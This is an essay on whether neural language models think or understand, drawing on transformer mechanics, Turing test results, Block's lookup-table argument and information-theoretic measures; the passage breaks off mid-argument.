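# Can neural networks think or understand? The conceptual tests and what they show about language models

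## What the question asks and how a language model works

A large language model is an artificial neural network that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the network until it does well on examples, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they write software, solve competition mathematics and talk about almost anything. People who know these systems well disagree about whether they think. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how one researcher sees genuine intelligence and another sees pattern matching in the same system, with no agreed way to decide who is right.

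Some of that disagreement is about the machines, but much of it is about the word "think", which covers four separate questions: does the system reason, does it understand, are its internal states about anything, and is it conscious? A person can consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

### Reasoning, understanding and aboutness

Reasoning is reaching a conclusion because the premises support it. Someone who reads that a shop closes at five, sees that it is six, and concludes that the shop is shut has reasoned. Someone who says "shut" because that word often follows "shop" has given the same answer without reasoning. Philosophers disagree about what the "because" in this definition requires. Some say the thinker must take the premises to justify the conclusion, while others require only a process with the right structure.

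Understanding a subject means grasping how its parts connect well enough to handle new cases. A pupil who works out how to cut an unfamiliar five-sided field into triangles has some understanding that a pupil who recites the formula for the area of a triangle may lack. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, point out that the word has no rigorous, universally accepted definition, and accounts differ on whether the ability to handle new cases is enough or must depend on an inner model of the subject.

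Intentionality is the philosophical term for being about something, and it has little to do with intending. The belief that Paris is in France is about Paris, and so is a road sign that reads "Paris". The sign's intentionality is derived, because it depends on the people who put the sign up and read it. Original intentionality is aboutness that a thing has by itself. When a language model prints "Paris", its readers take the word to mean the city, regardless of what happens inside the model. The harder question is whether some state of the network is about Paris independently of any reader.

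Thinking is the loosest of these words. In the sense that matters for machines, a system thinks when it moves from states that are about something to further states, by steps that depend on what those states are about. Reasoning is disciplined thinking, and understanding lets it go well in unfamiliar cases. The blogger Masley (2026), in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, says that many people use "thinking" to mean, above all, carrying a line of reasoning through to a case one hasn't met before. That seems right as a description of how people use the word, and it is at least something we can check.

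Whether a system is conscious is a separate question from whether it thinks or understands. Masley borrows the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be someone, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. The definitions above concern what supports what, how parts connect and what a state is about, not felt experience. Millière and Buckner note that many philosophers and cognitive scientists are willing to count unconscious processes as reasoning. Researchers who assess machines for consciousness also look for different evidence, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information between modules, and they can learn little about either from a test of inference.

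Someone may object to the separation because they hold that real understanding is a kind of experience. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from experiential understanding, which is the embodied, human kind. Lin holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the experiential kind. Anyone who insists on the experiential sense is asking about consciousness, which leaves the functional question unanswered.

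### How the network computes

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common version of this function replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −0.2, a unit using this function outputs 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. A single unit can compute only simple functions, but a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function from input to output.

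The software first splits text into tokens, which may be words or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "unhappiness", which a common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and refines these vectors layer by layer. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, does this using attention. Each token's vector takes in a weighted mix of information from the tokens before it, with larger weights for the more relevant ones. For example, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both animals and sport, and an earlier "baseball" can remove the animal features. After the final layer, the network converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

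The first stage of training, pretraining, uses text from the internet and other sources, often trillions of tokens. At each position the network computes P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁), the probability of each possible next token given the ones before. It then receives a penalty equal to −ln of the probability it gave the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. An algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole collection. Nobody specifies how the network should lower the penalty. Learning grammar helps, as does learning facts about the world and simple regularities such as which words tend to appear together.

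### From probabilities to text

The trained network gives each possible next word a probability, and a separate procedure picks the word. Suppose that after "The cat slept on the" a model gives "mat" 0.6, "sofa" 0.3, "moon" 0.1 and every other word zero. Greedy selection always picks "mat". Sampling picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks "moon" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature, T, makes the probabilities more even or less even. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides each result by their total so that they add up to one.

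| Temperature | mat | sofa | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Another common method, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities add up to a chosen total and drops the rest. With a total of 0.8, "mat" and "sofa" are kept and "moon" can't be selected. The selected word is added to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text to get the next word.

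Lin therefore separates the distribution a model has learned from the particular samples someone sees. Bland answers, for instance, may result from a low temperature and be weak evidence of what the model could produce. A test answer is also one sample from the distribution. Some benchmarks give credit if any of several attempts is right, and a model with a one-in-ten chance on each of ten independent attempts passes such a test 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

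### What later training adds

A network fresh from pretraining continues text plausibly but doesn't reliably follow instructions. Engineers train it further on prompts paired with good responses. They then have people compare or rank its answers, and adjust the weights towards the kind of answers people prefer. For mathematics and code, training can reward correct answers, whether or not they resemble anything a person wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes several answers to the same problem, an automatic checker scores each +1 or −1, and the algorithm shifts the weights towards the answers that scored better than the others. All of this training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned in pretraining, rather than adding a separate filter.

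Much of the training on checkable answers shapes the chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. Each token the model writes becomes part of its next input, so it can use partial results in later steps. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, cite theoretical work showing that a transformer cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass through its layers, and that writing intermediate tokens extends what it can compute. The evidence is mixed on whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer.

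Companies also connect models to search engines, databases and programs that run code. Lin describes GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So whether a model can do a task may depend on whether it has tools.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has written that next-token prediction is, as a matter of engineering fact, what a language model does. That description alone doesn't show that a model can't reason or understand, since Shanahan himself says that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has never seen. Many people still infer that it can't, and Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. People who make it overlook the later training, which optimises for things other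 than prediction, and mistake the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) ask why a reductionist would stop at "predicts tokens" rather than say that the machine only multiplies numbers. If the training objective makes it more than a number cruncher, they argue, then further training towards good advice should make it more than a token predictor. They compare this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers developed it as one. On their account, WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody reworked it for that purpose. They also note that a model trained on baseball and a model trained on baking both predict tokens, so that description doesn't explain why only the first can answer questions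 about who pitched well in the 1970s.

The Play-Doh argument bears on what a system is *for*, but it doesn't settle how the system works, since a system can be for giving advice and still give it by shallow means. Evidence from inside the network is more informative on that question. Van Duijn and colleagues report an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku writing rhymed couplets. Features for candidate rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before the second had begun, and when researchers suppressed the planned word or injected another, the second line changed. In this case at least, a system with a next-token objective had prepared something several tokens ahead.

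Both sides of this dispute appeal to evolution. Keller and Eisenmann observe that the simple objectives of survival and reproduction led to territories and friendships, so a simple objective doesn't imply simple processing. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) uses the human taste for sweet and fatty food to argue that an old objective still shapes behavior where it no longer helps. Both points hold. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the solution was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one, though the cipher was equally easy in both cases. Later reasoning models do much better on such tasks, but the probability of the answer still affects them. The training objective is therefore more useful for predicting where a model may fail than for establishing what it cannot do at all.

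### What a test score can hide

The opposite mistake is to infer an ability directly from a score. Cognitive scientists distinguish a system's performance on a test from its competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Millière and Rathkopf define both terms without assuming a human mind. Performance is how closely behaviour matches a standard of success, and competence is the computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can do well on an exam by cheating, or know the material but panic and do badly.

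A language model can do well on a test because the questions were in its training data. Keller and Eisenmann report that GPT-4 matched humans on false-belief tasks, which check whether someone expects a person to look for an object where that person last saw it. These tasks came from earlier publications and were probably in GPT-4's training data. When another group wrote new tests of the ability to infer what other people are thinking, GPT-4 scored about ten percentage points below humans.

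Like the panicking student, a language model can fail at a task it is able to do. In one study, people beat language models at tracking verb agreement through nested clauses, but the people had received instructions and practice while the models got only the question. When the psychologist Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The form of the question can also matter. A model may answer wrongly when asked which of two sentences is better English, yet assign the grammatical one a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating those probabilities as the model's competence and its prompted answers as its performance. This works well for grammar but less well for a proof that the model can reach only by writing out many steps first.

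A defender of a model could blame any failure on an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, so Millière and Rathkopf require that the obstacle actually lower the score and be independent of that ability. People still disagree about particular cases. Models did worse on letter puzzles when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Their opponents replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without tools. The score fits both explanations, so deciding between them requires a new test that doesn't involve counting.

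### Evidence or definition, output or process

Even a well-made test can play two different parts in an argument. As evidence, a pass makes it more likely that a system thinks, by an amount that depends on how often systems that don't think would pass as well:

odds after = odds before × P(pass | thinks) / P(pass | doesn't think)

Suppose nine in ten systems that think would pass a test, and so would three in ten systems that don't think. A pass then triples the odds that a system thinks. But if we later learn that the questions were in the training data, and that nine in ten systems that don't think would also have passed, the pass doesn't change the odds. Later findings can cancel evidence in this way, which is the sort of reason Millière and Buckner call performance "defeasible evidence" of competence.

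If the test is instead a definition of thinking, anything that passes is thinking, even if the questions leaked. One clear case of something that passes without thinking refutes that definition, but it barely weakens the test as evidence if such things are rare or impossible to build. People who argue about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, often talk past each other because some treat the test as a definition and others treat it as evidence.

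Tests can also be divided into output tests, which examine a system's answers, and process tests, which examine how it arrived at them. In a neural network, researchers can examine that process directly. A probe is a small program that reads information out of the network's internal states, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. An intervention changes those states to see whether the network's behaviour changes too. When researchers erased the information about number, models got worse at matching verbs to subjects, which shows that the models had been using it. A probe alone can't show that, and a powerful enough probe may work out the answer itself from information the network never used.

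Process tests can also turn into definitions, usually when they require a machine to do things as people do. Millière and Rathkopf reject that requirement, using addition as an example. A network with a general procedure for addition can add, even if no human ever used that procedure, whereas a network that stores a vast list of sums can't, because it fails on a sum outside the list.

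## Judging by conversation alone: the Turing test and the lookup-table objection

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes proposes using conversation to tell a thinking being from a machine. He allows that someone could build a machine that utters words, even one that cries out when a person touches it in a certain spot. But he denies that it could arrange its words to respond to the meaning of whatever anyone says to it, as even the dullest people can. He argues that reason is a universal instrument that works in every situation, while a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each act, and no machine could in practice contain enough of these arrangements.

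Descartes thought that answering everything sensibly requires either reason or an enormous stock of ready-made responses, and that the stock would be too big to build. Much of the modern argument is about whether those are the only two options and whether the stock would be too big.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a conversational test for machine thinking in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and has to say which is which. Turing preferred this game to the question "Can machines think?" because the answer depends on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", and he thought it absurd to settle the matter by opinion poll. He treated success in the game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, because a machine might think so differently from a person that it would lose.

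Turing answered several objections, including Ada Lovelace's that a machine can only do what people tell it to, and one based on consciousness. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, by this standard, you could be sure that a machine or another person thinks only by being that machine or person. In practice, people follow a polite convention that everyone thinks, and Turing wanted to extend it to a machine that could discuss its own sonnet and defend its choice of words. He granted that consciousness is mysterious, but didn't believe anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

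This argument works well against someone who demands certainty only from machines. But we judge other people by more than conversation, because we also know they have brains and life histories like ours. A machine that talks like a person may have neither, so we have to rely much more on the conversation when we judge it.

### What happened when people played the game

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026, preprint 2025), Jones and Bergen ran the game much as Turing described it. Each interrogator used a split screen to message a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one they thought was human. The players were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the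 human witness, which gave 1,023 games after exclusions.

The machines were three language models (GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and the older GPT-4o) and ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s that imitates a psychotherapist by spotting keywords. If someone mentions their father, for example, ELIZA prints a stock question about fathers. All the language models received a basic prompt with the game's instructions, some recent news, and a statement that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

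A machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
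| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if interrogators did no better than chance at finding the human. Careless interrogators would produce the same result, so the study included ELIZA as a check. Interrogators spotted ELIZA well above chance, so they were paying some attention. GPT-4.5 did better than a pass requires, since interrogators chose it as the human significantly more often than they chose the real person. A later version with 205 new participants ran for fifteen minutes. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place and won 59% of its games with the same persona. LLaMa won 56% and ELIZA 17%.

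The drop without the persona is the most informative result in the table. GPT-4.5's win rate was 73% with the persona and 36% with the basic prompt, and with the basic prompt it did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The model had the same weights in both conditions, and a few lines about slang and shyness are very unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. If passing the test were the definition of thinking, whether GPT-4.5 counted as thinking would depend on which prompt it was given.

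Jones and Bergen conclude that the game measures humanlikeness, specifically how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. The interrogators' behavior supports this. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In explaining their choices, they most often mentioned linguistic style, such as a typo. Some judged ELIZA to be human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

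The models' wins may still reflect more than tricks, because in this version of the game a machine has to look more human than a person who is also trying to win, whatever the interrogator types. But part of the credit belongs to whoever wrote the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen distinguishes between appearing humanlike, which the models can do, and working out what appearing humanlike would take, which they may be less able to do. Working that out requires reasoning about what other people expect, and in the winning games people had already done much of that reasoning.

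### Block's machine

The people who wrote the persona gave the model a strategy but left the replies to the model. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine whose replies were all supplied by people too. He used it to argue that no amount of good conversation is enough to make something intelligent, by which he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

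Block first strengthens the test so that his argument can't be dismissed as an attack on a weak version. Judges may reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary, for example, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with ELIZA, the program he had created. Block therefore drops the judge and makes the generous assumption that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. He also requires only the ability to pass, since a paralysed person or someone playing dumb could fail and still be intelligent. Under the resulting definition, a system has conversational intelligence if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. This also solves the persona problem, because GPT-4.5 has whatever capacity the persona brings out even in the games it loses.

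The argument against this definition then goes as follows.

1. If the definition is right, anything with the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks is intelligent.
2. People can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large team with enough time could in principle list every one in which the second speaker's replies are all sensible.
3. A very simple machine could use that list to reply sensibly to anything for an hour.
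4. That machine would not be intelligent.
5. So the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the interrogator types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. A smaller version stores a branching tree with a single reply at each point. If an interrogator could say only ten things, a tree for three turns would need 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 stored replies, and a fourth turn would add 10,000 more.

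The argument depends on the fourth premise. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any wit in its replies is the wit of the programmers who wrote them. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of those games is no evidence that the man is brilliant. Block adds that the machine's essential flaw is that it only matches strings, so it would be just as stupid if its list of replies had come about by a cosmic accident.

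Block accepts that minds unlike ours can be intelligent. He imagines Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films but whose minds work quite differently, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. He concludes only that at least one kind of process doesn't count as intelligent, so many other kinds still could.

### Does it matter that nobody could build it?

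The usual first objection is that the list is too long. Block estimates roughly that there are 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words, assumes "utterly arbitrarily" that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and supposes that an hour's conversation might contain a hundred. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The tree needs to branch only on the interrogator's fifty sentences, which still leaves about 10⁷⁵⁰ replies. A more careful estimate by the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, is larger. Even if the judge must build messages of at most 500 characters mostly from 10,000 common words, there are about 10³⁶⁷ possible messages at each turn. An hour with fifty exchanges then needs a tree with well over 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ points, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

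Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. The size of the list matters much more if the test is only evidence of thinking. The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whose view McDermott discusses, argue that Turing never offered a definition and claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in the game thinks. This matters because a machine that can't exist never passes the test, so it can't be a counterexample to Turing's claim. McDermott, however, says he doesn't see what difference this makes.

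Whether a lookup table could physically exist depends on the length of the conversation. In the five-minute games of Jones and Bergen, a typical conversation had eight messages. If the interrogator sent half of them, and each could be any of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences, the table would need about 10⁶⁰ replies. That is far more than we can store, though fewer than the atoms in the universe. The fifteen-minute conversations had about 22 messages, which would require about 10¹⁶⁵ replies. On these rough figures, the universe has too few atoms to store that table at one atom per reply.

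In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's table refutes the bare test and adds the requirement that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had already considered a similar amendment, which he credits to Daniel Dennett, and raised two objections. First, a rule about storage is a rule about the inside of the machine, so anyone who adopts it has conceded that process matters. Second, there may be no end to such amendments. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in your body could reply just as you would without a table that grows exponentially, and Block doubts that it would be thinking.

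This is a real concession but a small one, because Shieber's limit doesn't specify how a machine must work, and we can check it by measuring the machine's size without understanding the machine. The particle simulator is also a much less obvious counterexample than the table. Block says he only sketches the argument against it, and many people would say that an exact simulation of a thinking brain thinks. If that's the next counterexample, the amended test holds up fairly well.

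Block also suggests that his machine might be made smaller. People in a long test get bored and misread things, so a machine that only has to match them could combine a few small trees with "a bag of tricks" like ELIZA's. McDermott objects that this changes the kind of machine under discussion. If a judge gives her name and later asks for it, the full table needs a separate branch for every possible name, while a program with a memory slot for the name needs only one branch. But that slot is a small piece of ordinary programming, and a program with enough such pieces to hold a conversation would no longer be obviously stupid, so McDermott insists that the table be complete.

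### Where would the table come from?

McDermott's deeper objection is to the fourth premise. If a vast crew of writers composed the table by imagining each conversation, the table records their thoughts, and we credit the writers with the intelligence rather than the table. But the table could also be generated from a program. Suppose cognitive science someday produces a program that models a human mind, and that this program thinks. Programmers often speed up software by computing answers in advance and storing them. If this were done automatically for every possible input, the thinking program would become Block's table. McDermott concludes that we should grant the optimised version whatever mental states we grant the original, since it has the same intelligence and differs only in being limited to an hour of conversation.

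One attraction of this view is that if a program's computed answers were gradually replaced with stored ones, it would be hard to say at which answer the thinking ended. People who memorise their times tables still understand multiplication, and a program with a tenth of its answers stored seems little different from the original.

I don't think the conclusion follows. To work out what the program would say to some remark, the optimiser has to run the program or do something equivalent, and any thinking about the remark happens then. Reading out the stored result later takes no more thought than playing a recording. The gradual steps show that the boundary is vague, as most boundaries are. McDermott does establish that we can't dismiss the table just by watching the trivial search program at its front end. We have to look at the whole system and its history. This is a point about process,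 on which he and Block agree more than they seem to.

Hanoch Ben-Yami attacks the same premise from the opposite side in *Behaviorism and Psychologism* (2005). He agrees that the machine is unintelligent, but he locates the fault in its linguistic behaviour and considers its inner workings irrelevant. The machine can't tell you whether the light is on in the room, or mention the bird that has just hit the window, because its sentences have no connection to its surroundings. If Ben-Yami is right, a better behavioural test would expose the machine, and Block has shown only that typed chat is too narrow a test.

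Block could answer that eyes and ears can distinguish only a limited number of inputs, so a list could in principle cover every sequence of sights and sounds as well as every sequence of sentences. A robot with such a list would remark on the bird. The list would be even more absurdly long, but its length doesn't matter for a question about definitions. Ben-Yami's reply therefore seems right about the machine in the typing room but wrong about the robot, because even if the robot is unintelligent too, we couldn't tell from its behaviour.

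### Choi's measure of intelligence

If the trouble with the table is that it stores too much and works out too little, perhaps that can be measured. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the intelligence density of a system S as

I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can give to different inputs, and C is the length in bits of a full description of the system, including its stored data. Two outputs are independent if having one doesn't help you write a shorter description of the other. A system "knows" a subject, in Choi's sense, if C stays fixed while N grows without limit as the questions get bigger.

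By Choi's figures, for example, a 100-by-100 multiplication table takes about 70,000 bits, while the schoolbook method takes about 800 and works for numbers of any length. For Block's machine, Choi assumes a 100-word conversation drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, which allows 10,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁴⁰⁰ conversations. Each stored reply is also 100 words long, or about 1,300 bits, so the whole table takes about 10⁴⁰³ bits.

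| System | C (bits) | log₂ N | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of products, 100 × 100 | 70,000 | 13.3 | 0.0002 |
| Multiplication rules, 2-digit numbers | 800 | 13.3 | 0.017 |
| Multiplication rules, 100-digit numbers | 800 | 664 | 0.83 |
| Block's table, 100-word conversation | 10⁴⁰³ | 1,300 | 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ |

Choi tries to refute Block's machine by arguing that there are infinitely many arithmetic questions, so no finite table can answer them all, and a single question beyond the stored range exposes it. That is true, but Block never claimed that one table could pass at every length of conversation. His argument needs only that for any given length there is a table that passes, since an interrogator with an hour can't type a number that takes two hours to type. He also points out that no human could pass a test that lasted five hundred years.

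Choi's measure supports Block's conclusion. A program and a table can give exactly the same replies for an hour, but the measure scores them differently because of C, which describes what is inside them. Choi also adds a way to quantify the difference and a reminder that the table can't exist.

A pseudorandom number generator, a short program that produces numbers that look random, is a good test of whether the measure tracks intelligence. A toy version multiplies the last number by 7, adds 3 and keeps the final two digits, so 17 leads to 22, then 57, then 2. Choi gives such generators a density near zero because each output determines the next. But the definition counts outputs on *different inputs*. Suppose the input is the starting number, which can have any number of digits, and the program keeps that many digits of the result. Two unrelated starting numbers then give two unrelated results,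 and N grows tenfold with each extra digit while the program stays a few dozen characters long. The generator therefore meets the definition of "knowing" as well as the multiplication rules do. Successive outputs are predictable in multiplication too, since 756 × 91 follows from 756 × 90, but Choi doesn't count that against it. An even simpler program, which prints back whatever you type, also meets the definition.

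The obvious fix is to count only correct answers. Choi deliberately leaves correctness out of the definition, though elsewhere he says that correctness shows whether a system's output is directed at a subject. Adding it would exclude the generator, unless someone wants those particular numbers. For systems we already know give good answers, the measure then becomes a sensible way to compare how much each had to store to do so.

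### How much does a language model store?

A language model is far too small to be Block's table. LLaMa-3.1-405B, which passed the test in San Diego, has 405 billion weights, or about 6.5 × 10¹² bits at 16 bits each. Storing just one bit for each of Block's 10¹⁵ sensible sentences would take about 150 times as much space. So the model can't hold a separate reply for every possible opening remark, let alone for every conversation.

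Perhaps a language model is a simpler kind of lookup table, one that stores its training text and finds the nearest match. Language models do memorise some of that text. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they continued them word for word. They estimated that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorised at least 1% of its training set. Models reproduced more text when they were larger, when a passage appeared many times in the training data, and when the prompt included more of the passage. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues reported that the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel, but had not memorised most of the books they tested.

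The amount a language model can memorise is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so the models could retain them only by memorising. The models held about 3.6 bits per weight. If that figure carries over to LLaMa-3.1-405B, which is much larger than the models they tested, it could memorise about 1.5 × 10¹² bits. Meta trained it on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about a tenth of a bit per token. That's enough capacity for some heavily repeated books but far too little for all the training text. Morris and colleagues also found that once the data exceeded a model's capacity, the model memorised less about each individual text and began to do better on text it hadn't seen.

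None of this makes the model intelligent. Word-for-word checks miss looser kinds of reuse, such as a familiar joke with the names changed, and a system can be more than a pure lookup table without being a mind. Block's hybrid of small trees and tricks is one such system. It would do best at small talk, because people have written so much of it, so an interrogator who wants to find out more should move beyond familiar kinds of conversation. In Jones and Bergen's games, the interrogators who typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions identified the human most accurately. However, few interrogators tried this, and those who did may simply have been better at the task.

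## What a high rate of meaningful output shows

Fluent language models rarely produce gibberish, even though almost all randomly generated text is gibberish. Some people take this as evidence that the models reason. The strength of that evidence depends on how rare meaningful text is among all possible text, and on what besides reasoning could reliably produce it.

### Random typing and Shannon's generators

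Suppose someone types at random on a keyboard with 27 keys, one for each letter and one for the space. There are 27¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁴³, possible strings of 100 characters. How many of them are ordinary English depends on how predictable English is, which Claude Shannon measured in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) by having readers guess a text one letter at a time. They guessed most letters quickly, and Shannon calculated that each character carries only about 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information for someone who has seen the previous hundred. A bit is the information in one toss of a fair coin, so at roughly one bit per character, there are about as many ordinary strings of 100 characters as there are sequences of 100 coin tosses, which is 2¹⁰⁰ or about 10³⁰. Random typing therefore produces ordinary English about once in 10¹¹³ attempts.

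In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon built a series of text generators whose output increasingly resembled English. To imitate how often pairs of letters occur in English, he opened a book at random and wrote down a letter. He then turned to another page, read until he found that letter, wrote down the one after it, and repeated the process with the new letter. Pairs that are common in the book are therefore common in the output.

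If a generator copies some of the frequencies of English and its output carries F bits per character, it gives each ordinary English string of 100 characters a probability of about 2^(−100F). There are about 2¹⁰⁰ such strings, so we can estimate the generator's hit rate as their total probability, about 2^(−100(F − 1)). The table uses Shannon's samples and his 1951 estimates of F.

| What the generator copies | Start of Shannon's sample | F | Chance of 100 ordinary characters |
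|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ | 4.76 | 10⁻¹¹³ |
| Letter frequencies | OCRO HLI RGWR NMIELWIS | 4.03 | 10⁻⁹¹ |
| Letter pairs | ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE | 3.32 | 10⁻⁷⁰ |
| Letter triples | IN NO IST LAT WHEY | 3.1 | 10⁻⁶³ |
| Word frequencies | REPRESENTING AND SPEEDILY IS AN | 2.14 | 10⁻³⁴ |

Shannon also tried word pairs, which produced "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". He remarked that a ten-word stretch of this sample was not at all unreasonable. The hit rate rises by a factor of 10⁷⁹ between the first and last rows of the table, though the procedure never uses the meaning of any word.

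### Measuring selection

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposes a way to measure how far a result departs from chance. You rank all possible outcomes by preference, find the share that are at least as good as the one you got, and take the base-two logarithm of one divided by that share. A result that random tries would match once in a million scores 19.9 bits. The same idea works for a generator with a known hit rate:

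selection in bits = log₂(hit rate / chance rate)

For ordinary text of 100 characters, the chance rate is about 2⁻³⁷⁵, which gives these figures:

| Hit rate | Selection |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 355.6 bits |
| 1% | 368.8 bits |
| 50% | 374.5 bits |
| 99% | 375.5 bits |

Raising the rate of meaningful output from 50% to 99% adds log₂(0.99/0.5), or just under one bit out of about 375. A generator that prints gibberish 999,999 times in a million has already done about 95% of the selecting, measured in bits. Readers are still right to care about that last bit. If a page contains twenty passages of 100 characters, and each is independently meaningful half the time, only about one page in a million is meaningful throughout, compared with 82% of pages at a rate of 99%. But the target for a whole page is also twenty times as many bits, so the improvement is still a small fraction of the total.

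For a fluent generator, narrowing the target has a much larger effect than hitting it more often. Suppose a million strings of 100 characters would correctly answer some question. That is about 2²⁰ strings, compared with about 2¹⁰⁰ strings of ordinary English, so a generator that answers correctly half the time shows about 80 more bits of selection than one that writes ordinary English half the time.

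These numbers also depend on what counts as chance. *How to measure optimisation power* asks what "a million random tries" means, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* answers by assuming a default distribution, such as what we would expect if nobody acted. Fluent English takes about 375 bits of selection if the default is random typing, but only about 114 if it is Shannon's word-frequency generator. Neither default is the correct one, so a figure in bits means little if the default isn't given.

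### From selection to reasoning

The argument that a high hit rate shows reasoning goes like this.

1. A language model produces meaningful text nearly every time.
2. Without any selection, this would almost never happen.
3. So something selects the model's output for meaning.
4. The best explanation of that selection is that the model reasons.

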